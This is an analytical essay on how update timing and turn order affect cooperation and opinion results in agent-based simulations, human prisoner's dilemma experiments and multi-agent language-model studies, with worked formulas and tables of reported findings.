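1. In most social systems, no global clock makes everyone act at once. People act at different and unrelated times, on information that may be imperfect and out of date.
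2. A synchronous simulation has such a clock.
3. A simulation cannot support claims about a system if its result depends on a feature that the system lacks.
4. A simulation of a system without a global clock should therefore update its agents asynchronously, one at a time and in random order.

Huberman and Glance never state the third step in this form, but their argument needs it. They also put the burden of proof on those who assume synchrony, writing that the patterns of a biological structure call for continuous descriptions and asynchronous simulations unless someone demonstrates that global clocks synchronize its distant parts.

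The first three steps don't fully support the conclusion. They justify giving up the common clock, but not updating exactly one player at a time on perfectly current scores. Huberman and Glance point out that while one player starts a game with a neighbor, another pair may be finishing one. Yet in their main simulation, interactions never overlap and scores are always current. When they let players compare old scores, some cooperation returned. Their first premise therefore fits this delayed run better than the run on which they based their conclusion.

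Fatès objects to the third step. He calls the argument from the missing clock "somewhat incomplete", because a model is a simplification and need not reproduce every detail. That is true of most details, but a modeler can safely leave one out only if the result stays the same without it. At b = 1.85, switching from synchronous to asynchronous updating changes the result from about a third of players cooperating to none. Fatès does not use his objection to defend synchronous updating. He would rather have researchers estimate how well a model withstands changes of schedule than argue about which schedule is right, since the degree of synchrony in a real system is hard to measure.

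### Clocks that exist, and clocks that keep poor time

Some real systems are synchronized. Huberman and Glance concede that seasons and clocks can synchronize metabolism and reproduction in living things. People also design institutions that synchronize decisions. A sealed-bid auction collects every bid before any bidder learns the others' bids, so a simulation that let each bidder see the previous bids would be artificial.

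A clock such as a breeding season also has to synchronize enough of the population to produce the result. If one animal in five skipped each season, breeding would still be seasonal, but too few animals would act at the same time for cooperation to survive in Nowak and May's original setting.

One-at-a-time updating is also an idealization, because it assumes that actions and news of them are instant. Grilo and Correia place biological and social systems somewhere between the two extremes, and their 2007 simulations show why testing only the extremes can be unsafe. With the copying exponent m at 8 and b at 1.35, the share of cooperators differed by only 2 percentage points between α = 1 and α = 0.1, so a researcher who ran only those two values would have called the model robust to timing. At α = 0.5, however, the share was 23 points lower than at α = 1. Such cases were exceptions, as cooperation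 generally rose or fell steadily with α, and they became rarer when Grilo and Correia replaced some of the grid's links with random ones.

Partial synchrony also simplifies timing by assuming that every agent has the same chance of updating, independently of the others. Farmers who all plant after the same rain act together in bursts separated by long quiet periods, so no single value of α describes their timing.

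### People playing with and without rounds

Economists have tested whether timing changes what people do, since an effect seen only in simulated players might be a quirk of simple update rules. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 60 seconds at a time, with a new random partner each time. In the continuous version, players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, their partners saw the switch almost immediately, and earnings accumulated second by second. In another version, the 60 seconds were divided into eight equal rounds, and players saw each other's choice only when a round ended. In a third, they made one choice that counted and learned their partner's choice at the end.

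Mutual cooperation for the full 60 seconds earned 10 points, and a cooperator facing a defector earned nothing. Friedman and Oprea varied the other two payoffs. The table gives the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation after 12 games of practice.

| Temptation payoff | Payoff for mutual defection | Continuous | Eight rounds | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93.1% | 75.0% | 0% |
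| 18 | 4 | 89.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All games | | 89.3% | 25.0% | 0% |

The computer chose each player's starting action at random, yet pairs that did not start out cooperating typically reached mutual cooperation within three seconds. Most kept cooperating until the last few seconds.

Friedman and Oprea explain this by how quickly a partner can retaliate. Suppose the temptation payoff is 18 points and mutual defection yields 4. A player who breaks off cooperation gains at a rate of 8 points per game until the partner responds, then loses at a rate of 6 for the rest of the game. In continuous time, the median response took 0.62 seconds, about 1% of the game, so the gain was about 0.08 points. With eight rounds, the partner cannot respond until the next round, so the gain is a full point.

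This also explains why cooperation did not unravel backward from the end, as standard theory predicts when both players know when the game will stop. Let x be the temptation payoff, y the payoff for mutual defection, and τ the response time as a fraction of the game. A player who waits for the partner to defect first loses at most

(x + y − 10)τ

compared with defecting at the ideal moment. For x = 18 and y = 4, this is 0.12 points in continuous time and 1.5 points with eight rounds. Defecting too early costs more the earlier it happens, so when responses are fast, waiting is nearly always a good choice.

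Under further assumptions about when players plan to defect, Friedman and Oprea derived a formula for the median share of time in mutual cooperation:

1 − √2 × xτ / (10 − y).

With the same payoffs, the formula predicts 93% cooperation for 60 rounds, 47% for eight and none for four or two. The researchers then tested these predictions in new sessions with between 2 and 60 rounds. Cooperation never took hold with two or four rounds, rose as the rounds became shorter, and came close to the continuous level with 60. The researchers acknowledge that other equilibria of the game would give different predictions, but the formula fits well for one tested on new data.

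The 60-round sessions also help to separate the effect of simultaneous moves from the effect of delayed responses. Players in these sessions still moved simultaneously, once a second, but cooperated almost as much as players who could move at any time. Most of the difference between continuous time and eight rounds must therefore come from the delay before a partner can respond rather than from simultaneous moves.

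In other conditions, simultaneity can affect cooperation. *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Ghidoni and Suetens, 2022) compared repeated games in which partners moved at the same time with games in which one moved after the other. Moving in turn raised cooperation by around 40 percentage points when the incentives to cooperate were intermediate. In both versions, cooperation was low when the incentives were very weak and high when they were very strong. In theory, mutual cooperation is possible in equilibrium under the same conditions in both versions. Ghidoni and Suetens attribute the difference to uncertainty about what the other player will do, which is smaller when players take turns.

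People also respond to the length of a delay in ways that some theory doesn't predict. Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, used a simple game about when to act and found that people behaved very differently in continuous time than in rounds. In some settings, equilibrium theory predicts that any lag in players' reactions will make continuous play collapse to the level seen in rounds. Calford and Oprea instead found that behavior was close to that in rounds when lags were long and close to the ideal of continuous time when they were short.

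### Replication, random endings and larger groups

*Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) replicated the high cooperation with different payoffs, procedures and participants, mostly students at the University of Bologna. Players could switch every 0.16 seconds. In games that lasted a fixed 60 seconds, the median cooperation rate after 12 games was 91%. This measure is slightly more generous than Friedman and Oprea's because it counts the time a player spends cooperating even while the partner defects. Over all 23 games, the median was 84% and the mean 65.5%.

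Bigoni and colleagues also found that continuous time can reverse the effect of knowing how long a game will last. In an earlier experiment with rounds, Pedro Dal Bó had found that people cooperate more when a short game ends at random than when they know its length. In Bigoni and colleagues' continuous games averaging 20 seconds, mean cooperation was instead higher when the length was fixed (63.3%) than when it was random (52.3%). With experience, people usually learn to defect sooner in games with a known number of rounds, but in the 60-second continuous games the final breakdown of cooperation came later, moving from about 18 seconds before the end to about 7.

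The evidence is weaker for the reversal than for the replication. Bigoni and colleagues did not run a version with rounds, so the comparison is between separate experiments. Their explanation is that players learn from experience that cooperation is worthwhile, but learn more slowly when many games stop unpredictably after a few seconds, because defectors do relatively well in very short games.

High cooperation in continuous time does not carry over to larger groups. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) had groups of two to nine people play in continuous time for a random period averaging 60 seconds. They kept the payoffs for full cooperation, full defection and a lone defector or cooperator the same for every group size. Average cooperation fell steadily as groups got larger, from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Groups of four or more lost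 almost all their cooperation within the first minute. Players in these groups could see how many others were cooperating but not who had defected. Since everyone played in continuous time, the experiment does not show whether people would have cooperated even less in rounds.

Huberman and Glance found that cooperation in grid simulations disappears when players move at different times. Friedman and Oprea cite this finding, but report that people cooperated far more when they could move at different times. The two results are compatible because anticipating retaliation sustained cooperation in the laboratory, and players on the grid cannot do this; they copy whoever scored best. The experiments show that timing can be a real cause of cooperation among people, but not that either schedule in the grid model represents how people behave.

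### What agreement between schedules is worth

Researchers often answer doubts about a schedule by showing that another schedule gives the same result. Philosophers of science call this kind of test robustness analysis and disagree about how much it proves.

Every model of a population contains simplifications, so you cannot tell from a single model whether its result comes from the essential assumptions or from the simplifications. In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins proposed building several models that share the essential assumptions but simplify in different ways. If the models agree, the result probably does not depend on any one simplification.

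Michael Weisberg turned this into a procedure in 2006. The researcher looks for a result that several models share, then for the common structure that produces it, and infers that if a real system has this structure and nothing else interferes, the result will follow. Changing the models further shows where this inference fails. Researchers have to observe a particular system to find out whether it has the structure.

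In 1993, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober questioned whether agreement among models is evidence about the world. If researchers know that one of the models is true, then anything all the models imply is also true. But if they know that every model is false, or don't know whether any is true, it is unclear why agreement should count as evidence. The models may agree because of something they share that the world lacks. Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argued in 2011 that models in practice share many unrealistic assumptions, so these assumptions are seldom independent, and varying one leaves the rest in place. They regard robustness analysis as a way to discover hypotheses, not to confirm them.

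Orzack and Sober's objection applies only partly to proofs about schedules. No one can list every possible model of a society, but the theorem about agents who never abandon what they adopt covers every schedule in which everyone keeps getting turns. It therefore covers a real population's timing, as long as everyone in that population keeps getting turns. The theorem does not establish whether real people follow that adoption rule.

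Simulations cover only the schedules that someone has run, and agreement among their results can mislead in at least two ways. First, the result may come from another assumption that the simulations share. At b = 1.3, for example, cooperation survives under both schedules, but players copy their best-scoring neighbor in both. Its survival therefore doesn't depend on which of the two schedules is used, but it may still depend on the copying rule. Second, the schedules may differ less than their names suggest, as they do under the slow replicator rule, where agreement is to be expected.

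If two runs differ only in their schedule but give different results, and the researcher has matched the number of updates and let both runs settle, then the schedule helps produce the result in that model. The difference does not show that either run is correct.

### Applying the distinction

A result that depends on timing is an artifact if the schedule corresponds to nothing in the system the modeler wants to represent. It is a finding about timing if the schedule corresponds to something researchers have measured in that system.

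By this test, the 32% cooperation at b = 1.85 is an artifact when a modeler uses it to describe neighbors who each decide in their own time. It could be a finding about a species with a short breeding season, if field data showed that nearly all the animals reproduce at the same time and the rest of the model also fit them. Universal defection under one-at-a-time updating can also be an artifact, for example in a model of people who learn of their neighbors' success months late.

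Many results can't be classified as either an artifact or a finding, because nobody has measured the timing of the real system. A modeler can still publish such a result with its condition stated, for example that cooperation survives at a given payoff if more than about 90% of players revise their strategies at the same time. A reader who knows the system can then judge whether the condition holds.

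The measurement has to concern the part of timing that drives the result. Friedman and Oprea's players cooperated almost as much in one-second rounds as in continuous time, so knowing that people do not act in unison would not be enough to model them. A modeler needs to know how soon a partner can respond.

A rough estimate of the synchrony rate α is the chance that an agent acts before it can learn what the others have just done. If shopkeepers change their prices at random moments, once every ten days on average, and notice a rival's new price after one day, the chance that a shopkeeper changes prices during that day is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. A model of these shops with α = 0.1 and one step per day has a schedule based on data, although it still assumes that the shopkeepers act independently.

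Friedman and Oprea open with the example of US airlines, which in the early 1990s used a computerized system to change their fares rapidly and monitor their rivals' fares. According to the US Department of Justice, this made it easier for them to keep prices high together and cost consumers up to $2 billion. A simulation that updated fares in monthly rounds would leave out the rapid responses under investigation. If high prices appeared in the model only when airlines could respond quickly, that dependence on timing would be the main finding.

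## Do groups of language-model agents behave differently when the order of turns changes?

Turn order changes how a group behaves when each agent acts once and passes its decision to the next, and the effect can be very large. There is less evidence on groups whose members keep revising their views, and it is more mixed.

A language-model agent is a program that describes a situation to a language model in a written prompt and treats the model's reply as the agent's action. In the simulations described so far, the update rule was usually a formula such as "copy the best-scoring neighbor", but here it is the language model together with its prompt. Unlike a formula, a language model may take seconds to reply, and some replies take longer than others. The agents also read what others have written, so the order of turns affects the arguments an agent reads as well as the choices it sees.

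### How simulations schedule the agents

Simultaneous rounds are common. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), ten agents played ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, all the agents decided at the same time how much of their wealth to put into a shared pool, which was then tripled and divided equally.

Other simulations have agents take turns, sometimes relying on them to follow an order set only in the prompt. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) used software with no built-in turn-taking, so it instructed its four players to wait until the previous player had returned from a separate room.

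*When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), a simulation of opinions in a network, uses asynchronous updating to avoid artificial oscillations. It also repeats Huberman and Glance's argument that real social systems have no global clock to make everyone update at once.

A program can save time by sending requests for many agents at once, but the schedule then depends on how it handles the replies. If it waits for every reply and applies them all together, updating is synchronous and the server's response times have no effect. If it applies each reply on arrival, the agents have all read the same snapshot, but the quickest reply takes effect first, which matters when two agents want the same item. If the program also sends each agent's next request as soon as the previous one is answered, the schedule is event-driven, with no rounds, and agents with quicker replies act more often.

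*Implementing Agents in JavaScript* (2025) contrasts processing all actions in a batch with processing each on arrival, and considers the second more realistic for distributed agents. *SimWorld* (Ren, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated city that offers both modes. In synchronous mode, the simulator waits until every agent has submitted an action. In asynchronous mode, each agent submits an action when it is ready, and every 0.1 seconds the simulator processes the actions that have arrived.

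Suppose two agents in asynchronous mode observe the city at the same moment, and their replies take two and three seconds. The first agent acts about ten processing intervals before the second, which acts on a view of the city that is three seconds old. The program doesn't specify this order, and it could change if the researcher repeated the run when the server was busier. No published study appears to measure how much such differences in response time change a simulation's results.

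### Loan decisions passed down a chain

The largest reported effect of turn order comes from a simulation of automated lending. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) generated 5,760 loan applications covering every combination of six attributes, including credit score, income and visa status. Four agents, acting as a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager, assessed each application in turn. They ran on the same language model and differed only in their instructions. Each agent read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last agent made the final decision.

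The researchers kept the applications and instructions the same and changed only the order of the roles. The table shows how the share of approved applications varied. A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and their number roughly indicates its size.

| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval | Highest approval | Standard deviation across orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 24 (all) | 36.4% | 97.8% or 95.4% | 19.0 points |
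| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 24 (all) | 71.5% | 93.2% | 6.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | 8.4 points |

The paper gives two maximums for the small model, 97.8% in a chart and 95.4% in a summary table. The chart covers decisions at every position in the chain, which may explain the difference. The main text also gives a minimum of 67% for small models and a range of 14 points for large ones, neither of which matches the detailed results. The effect is still far too large to be chance, because with 5,760 applications and an approval rate near 80%, random variation in the replies would typically shift the rate by only about half a percentage point.

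Approval was lowest when the risk manager went first. Changing the order also changes who has the final say, so a simple calculation helps to show when the first agent should matter more than the last. Suppose each later agent copies the decision before it with probability c and otherwise decides for itself. If the four roles' own approval rates are r₁ to r₄, in order of turn, the final approval rate is

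c³r₁ + c²(1 − c)r₂ + c(1 − c)r₃ + (1 − c)r₄.

The first agent's rate has more weight than the last agent's when c is above about 0.68. At c = 0.9, the weights are 73% for the first agent and 10% for the last. At c = 0.5, they are 12.5% and 50%.

Bajaj and colleagues report that agents running on large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time. With that much agreement, the final approval rate would be almost exactly the first agent's own rate, and the 24 orders would produce only about four different results. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the roles' approval rates would also have to differ by as much as 21.7 points before the agents interacted. But the paper reports that these rates were much closer together when each role acted alone, so that finding and the agreement figure can hardly both be true of that model.

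With the small model, agents did more than copy each other. Copying alone would produce a weighted average of the four roles' own rates, which cannot vary more than those rates do. So if those rates were close together, the earlier agents' text must have changed how later agents judged the applications. For example, Bajaj and colleagues found that denials rose by 23% when an earlier agent used hedged wording such as "slightly elevated but acceptable" instead of neutral wording for the same data.

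The paper also claims that order matters more as models get larger, but its figures show the opposite for approval rates, whose range fell from about 60 points to about 22. Agreement between agents increased with model size.

In a parallel version, the four agents assessed each application independently, with no turn order among them, and a fifth agent, the judge, made the decision. The large Llama model approved 81.7% of applications in this version, close to its average of 83.1% across the sequential orders. The small Llama model approved 98.3%, including 95% of those from applicants with low credit scores, so its decisions barely distinguished between good and bad risks.

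### Debates in which agents can change their minds

Agents in a debate speak more than once, so they have a chance to correct early mistakes. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested whether this removes the advantage of speaking first. Each debate had two agents running on a weaker model and one on a stronger model. They answered multiple-choice questions over four rounds, speaking in the same order each round, and the majority of their last answers became the group's answer. The researchers compared debates where the strong agent spoke first with those where it spoke last, using ten pairs of models and about 800 questions.

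Each agent answered the questions before the debate, and influence was measured on those where the strong and weak agents disagreed. When the strong agent spoke last, its answer prevailed substantially less often and the group was less accurate. The effect remained after three more rounds, although a pilot study had shown that agreement and accuracy mostly stopped changing by the fourth round.

This effect comes from speaking order, which changes what later agents write. The order in which an agent reads finished texts can have the opposite effect. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which agents wrote their views independently and the researchers then changed the order of those views in the prompt. Views placed later had more influence. So even when agents answer in parallel, the result could depend on the order in which a judge reads their answers.

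The effect of speaking order faded in political debates. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent exchange opening statements, ten rounds of argument and closing statements. They tried all six speaking orders and used another language model to score each agent's attitude from 1 to 7.

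Speaking order had a statistically significant effect on average attitudes in debates about abortion, climate change and gun violence. Early in the debate, all the agents leaned further right if the Republican spoke first and further left if the Democrat did. By the closing statements, attitudes tended to be the same whichever agent had started.

The results may differ because the political agents had fixed identities to return to. Suppose two debaters take turns, and each moves to a weighted average of its own fixed leaning, with weight w, and the position it has just heard. If w = 0, the second speaker adopts the first speaker's position and nothing changes after that, so the order determines the outcome. If w is above 0, the debaters approach the same final positions whoever speaks first, and each round multiplies the remaining effect of the order by (1 − w)².

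With leanings of 7 and 1 and w = 0.3, the debaters settle near 4.5 and 3.5 no matter which one speaks first. If the debater with a leaning of 7 speaks first, the other begins at 5.2 instead of 1, but less than a thousandth of that difference remains after ten rounds.

In the question-answering debates, agents had no assigned opinion to return to, so w may have been close to zero. Consistent with this explanation, when Xu and colleagues gave the strong agent a less agreeable personality, which should raise w, it regained some of its influence and accuracy improved. But the two studies also used different models and measures, so comparing them does not establish the cause.

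### Populations that update repeatedly

*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) compares synchronous and sequential updating most directly. Twelve agents in a network each reported the probability that a claim about a fictional campus was true. At each update, an agent saw its own previous report and those of its neighbors. In the second round, the program gave an official source to the three agents with the most connections, to three agents chosen at random, or to none, depending on the run.

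Imel and Qi ran 1,728 simulations of six rounds each, covering every combination of 16 claims, 12 random starting points, three ways of delivering the source and three update schedules. The schedules were synchronous updating, a fixed sequential order and an order reshuffled every round. All the simulations used one small model, Qwen3-4B.

The experiment scored agents by Brier loss, the squared difference between the reported probability and the truth value (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). The main question was whether the schedule changed the benefit of giving the source to well-connected agents instead of random ones. This benefit was 0.0063 under synchronous updating and 0.0048 under reshuffled order. The difference was 0.0015, with a 95% interval from −0.0093 to 0.0132, so the experiment did not establish that the schedule had an effect.

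The experiment did not establish that the schedules are equivalent either. The interval lies within the practical margin of 0.02 that Imel and Qi set in advance, but they state that their decision rule does not identify equivalence. The comparison also measures only the benefit of choosing well-connected agents, so it would still be zero if a schedule raised the loss by the same amount however the source was delivered. The experiment did not establish that choosing well-connected agents helped under any schedule, so there was no clear benefit for the schedule to change.

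When the source went to well-connected agents, the final variance between agents' opinions averaged 0.0049 under synchronous updating and 0.0024 under fixed sequential order. Imel and Qi give no interval for this difference. The lower variance under sequential order could arise because information can travel through several agents in one round, which brings their opinions closer together.

A difference in spread can leave the average loss almost unchanged. For any group of agents,

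average Brier loss = (average report − truth)² + variance of the reports.

If the average report stays the same, reducing the variance from 0.0049 to 0.0024 lowers the loss by only 0.0025. A researcher interested in accuracy could reasonably ignore that change, but halving the variance matters to a researcher studying polarization.

All three schedules also used the same wording for each claim, so agreement between them could not have revealed that the agents' probabilities were inconsistent. In states taken from these simulations, the probabilities that agents gave a claim and its negation added up to about 1.18 on average instead of 1.

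### Predicting opinions without a common clock

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) asked whether an equation fitted to the behavior of language-model agents could predict how groups of them would change their opinions. In each group, 32 agents exchanged messages about either a mathematics problem with two possible answers or a political statement. Each agent was told that it tended to agree with some of its contacts and disagree with others. In the main experiment, all the agents updated together for eight rounds.

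The fitted equation calculates the probability of an agent's next opinion from its own leaning and its contacts' current opinions. In one version, every agent revises its opinion in every round, while in a continuous-time version, agents revise at random times.

El and colleagues then repeated the experiment with agents updating one at a time. They divided each time step into 1,000 intervals and gave every agent a 0.05% chance of updating in each one, so an agent updated once every two steps on average. When it updated, it read the latest message from each contact. They refitted both versions to these runs. The table shows the percentage of later opinions that each method predicted correctly from the starting opinions, for questions not used in the fitting.

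| Prediction method | Synchronous, political | Synchronous, mathematics | Asynchronous, political | Asynchronous, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume nobody changes | 71.6 | 57.7 | 76.9 | 65.0 |
| Everyone revises each round | 76.7 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 54.7 |
| Agents revise at random times | 80.3 | 67.8 | 78.5 | 65.9 |

The asynchronous results were weaker than the synchronous ones, although El and colleagues describe them as similar. The continuous-time version beat the assumption that nobody changes by about 9 and 10 points in the synchronous runs, but by only 1.6 and 0.9 points in the asynchronous ones. The version with common rounds did worse than assuming no change.

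The schedule may not be the only reason. Agents made about four updates each in the asynchronous runs and eight in the synchronous ones, so the runs differed in number of updates as well as schedule. With fewer updates, a prediction of no change becomes more accurate. At this rate, an agent also has about a 61% chance of not updating in a given step, which contradicts the assumption that every agent revises every round. The rerun was also small, with one run for each combination of question and network, all using GPT-4o-mini. El and colleagues tested a group of 64 agents built on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but not in the asynchronous experiment.

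The results of the rerun are prediction scores, so they do not show whether groups reached consensus more or less often, or what happened to agents that kept changing sides. In the main experiment, agents that switched more than twice were the second most common type in most settings, and El and colleagues acknowledge that synchronous updates can cause oscillations. Their networks had symmetric ties, like the threshold networks whose two-step cycles disappear under sequential updating. Counting these agents in asynchronous runs with the same number of updates would show how much synchronous updating contributed to the switching.

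### Why the tests give different answers

In the lending chain, each agent acts once, so only later agents can undo the first agent's influence. When agents update repeatedly, an early difference may fade, as it did in the political debates, or become permanent if the agents agree before any of them corrects it.

The tests also differ in what they compare. Bajaj and colleagues compared specific orders, such as the risk manager first against the data scientist first, whereas Imel and Qi drew their sequential orders at random and averaged over many runs. If one order raises a result and the reverse order lowers it, the two effects can cancel in the average. The small effect in Imel and Qi's main comparison therefore does not contradict the large one in the lending chain.

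### The missing test in social dilemmas

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to put language-model agents in the same social dilemma and change only the schedule. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* varied factors such as the language model and whether players could see each other's behavior, but players always decided simultaneously. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used a game in which players take turns either passing or taking 75% of a shared resource, which ends the game. Some models took the resource less often as the second player than as the first. This suggests that their position in the game matters, but the experiment compared two roles under one schedule.

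*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest counterpart to Nowak and May's model. In its experiment, 625 language-model agents on a grid, each with four neighbors, played a prisoner's dilemma in rounds. A player earned 7 points for cooperating with a cooperator, 10 for defecting against one, and nothing against a defector, so b is about 1.43 in the notation used earlier.

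The study varied the language model and the network, and compared the agents with people who had played the same game. With the best-matching model, agents on the grid cooperated in 29% of their choices on average, compared with 37% for people. Cooperation rates also varied much less among agents than among people, with standard deviations of 7 and 17 percentage points respectively.

Using rounds is justified here because the people also played in rounds. The experiment does not show whether cooperation would rise or fall if each agent acted as soon as its reply was ready. The thresholds found for Nowak and May's players cannot be used to predict this, because they depend on players copying the neighbor with the highest score. The language-model agents had no such rule. Their prompts listed what their neighbors had chosen and earned in the previous round, and the language model produced the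 next choice.

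## What changes when some agents act faster than others?

A faster agent usually acts more often and on newer information. A language-model agent that takes L seconds to reply and immediately starts its next reply acts every L seconds on information that is L seconds old. Speeding up the model therefore changes both how often the agent acts and how old its information is. These can also vary separately. An agent might act once a minute on fresh information, or every second on information that is a minute old. A slow network that delays all messages equally doesn't make any agent faster than another, but every agent waits longer for a response.

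Few studies vary shared delay, unequal delay and unequal rate separately. The most direct experiment on cooperation between language-model agents varied only the shared delay.

### A delay that both players share

Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, had two language-model agents play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds. Every second, each agent chose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points, mutual defection gave each 1, and a defector earned 5 against a cooperator. Each choice took effect and became visible to the partner after a delay of 0 to 20 seconds.

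In the prompt, the researchers told each agent about the delay, listed the strategy changes over the last 15 seconds, and asked it to maximize its own reward. They did not suggest exploiting the delay. They assigned both agents the same personality, agreeable, neurotic and not very conscientious. They ran ten trials for each delay with GPT-5-mini and with Claude Sonnet 4, and measured the last 20 seconds of each trial.

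With both models, mutual cooperation fell at moderate delays and partly recovered at long ones. Mutual defection hardly changed. The share of time in which one player exploited the other rose and then fell as the delay grew.

Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the fall in cooperation to late retaliation, as Friedman and Oprea did for people. Under these payoffs, a defector gains 10 points before retaliation takes effect if the delay is 5 seconds, and 40 points if it is 20 seconds. In one trial with a 5-second delay, an agent inferred from the lack of retaliation that its partner was patient, and chose to defect.

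Their explanation of the recovery depends on these agents mostly retaliating in kind after a defection but soon returning to cooperation. At moderate delays, one defection could set off a chain of exploitation and counter-exploitation. At delays of 15 or 20 seconds, each step took so long that these chains were rarer.

The researchers tested this with simple players. With a probability of 0.8 or 0.9, a player followed tit-for-tat, copying the partner's last move. Otherwise, its probability of defecting rose by 0.1 or 0.2 with each second of delay. Averages over 500 runs largely reproduced the fall and recovery in cooperation. But the probability of defecting reaches 1 at a delay of 10 or 5 seconds, so the model doesn't show that cooperation would recover if longer delays kept making defection more tempting.

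The length of the game may also explain part of the recovery. At a delay of 20 seconds, neither player sees any choice by the other until second 20. Their responses to those first choices take effect between seconds 40 and 60, the period the researchers measured, so there is no time for a response to a response. At a delay of 5 seconds, the measured period comes after seven to ten successive responses. Making the game longer in proportion to the delay would show whether cooperation still recovers when chains of responses have time to develop.

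Cooperation is possible in theory even with long delays. Nishimoto and colleagues cite a proof by Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers that patient players can sustain cooperation by waiting long enough before they respond.

Both agents in the experiment had the same delay and chose equally often, so it does not test unequal speed. The researchers do introduce the experiment with an example of unequal speed, in which robots have connection delays of 1 and 50 milliseconds. Under the game's rules, a player's temptation to defect depends on the other player's delay. If one player has a delay of 1 second and the other 10, the faster player gains 20 points by defecting before retaliation takes effect, and the slower player gains only 2. We don't yet know whether language-model agents would use this advantage.

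### When punishment arrives late

Delay can also lie between a population and the institution that polices it. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, models agents who gain from "radical" behavior but risk punishment. The share of radical agents, x, changes at the rate

x(1 − x)[a − C·p(x(t − Δ))],

where a is the advantage of radical behavior before punishment and C is the cost of being punished. The probability of punishment, p, rises with the share that the institution observed Δ units of time ago.

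Without delay, the share settles at an equilibrium x\*. If it rises, punishment increases and brings it back down. With a long enough delay, punishment is still increasing after the share has started to fall, which pushes it too low, and the institution then relaxes too late. The critical delay is

Δc = π/(2b), with b = C·x\*(1 − x\*)·p′(x\*),

where b measures how strongly punishment pulls the share back toward equilibrium. At Δc, punishment lags behind behavior by exactly a quarter of a cycle. Shorter delays let small swings die out, and longer ones make them grow to a limited size. A sharper response to small changes raises b, so the system tolerates less delay.

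Itkin then simulated 240 agents on a network for 500 steps, with 50 runs per setting. Fixed agents ignored the alarm, and reactive agents responded only to its latest available level. The third group used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation and updates it from experience. The table shows the percentage of runs that Itkin classed as "runaway", meaning the radical share exceeded 40% at some point in the second half of the run.

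| Delay in steps | Fixed | Reactive | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 80 | 18 |
| 8 | 0 | 96 | 32 |
| 14 | 0 | 96 | 50 |
| 20 | 0 | 96 | 66 |

By design, nothing the institution does affects fixed agents. Reactive agents all became radical at about the same time, whenever the alarm was low, and punishment came too late to stop them. Itkin suggests that Q-learning agents were steadier because their tables retained the effects of past punishment.

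"Runaway" sounds more dramatic than the behavior it describes, since the average radical share in the second half of these runs never exceeded 30%. The runaway rate also depends on the cutoff, falling from 100% with a cutoff of 30% to 64% with a cutoff of 50% for reactive agents at a delay of 20, although the ranking of the three groups stays the same. On a denser network, 27% of reactive runs ran away even without delay. Some models stay stable at any delay, as Itkin acknowledges, citing Iijima.

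Every agent in the model acts once per step, so the model can't compare fast agents with slow ones, but it does show how speeding up the whole population can matter. An institution that responds after 90 minutes is 1.5 steps late if agents decide every hour and three steps late if they decide every half hour. In Itkin's runs, 90% of reactive populations were stable at a delay of two steps, and 62% ran away at three. If the gain and punishment per decision stayed the same, doubling the agents' pace could therefore destabilize the system without any change in the institution.

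Itkin replaced the fixed regulator with a learning one that had the same delay, but this didn't clearly solve the problem. Runaway fell from 32% to 20% of Q-learning runs, a difference that could be due to chance, and smaller oscillations became more common.

### How much language-model agents differ in speed

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) measured speed in a game designed to study deception. Four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one that loses them a point. Only one agent knows which room is bad. The agents talk for 35 seconds, then can both talk and vote for a room for another 35 seconds. The game runs continuously, so an agent misses whatever happens while it is composing a message.

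GPT-5.6 Terra was the fastest model, with a median of 2.4 seconds per turn and 13 turns per game. Grok 4.6 was the slowest, with 8.7 seconds per turn and 4 turns per game. Multiplying these figures gives about 31 seconds per game for GPT-5.6 Terra and 35 for Grok 4.6, so the faster model took more than three times as many turns in a similar total time.

The slower models did not do consistently worse. Among agents without the secret information, the fastest model entered the bad room in 33% of its games and the slowest in 39%, but the second fastest did so in only 25%. Informed agents got a food room to themselves in 86% to 100% of games, with no clear relation to speed. This may be partly because the game accepted votes for 45 seconds after the announced deadline, so that slow agents would not lose their vote. The models also differ in ways other than speed, and Casey and colleagues note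 that isolating the effect of speed would require analyzing runs by the same model.

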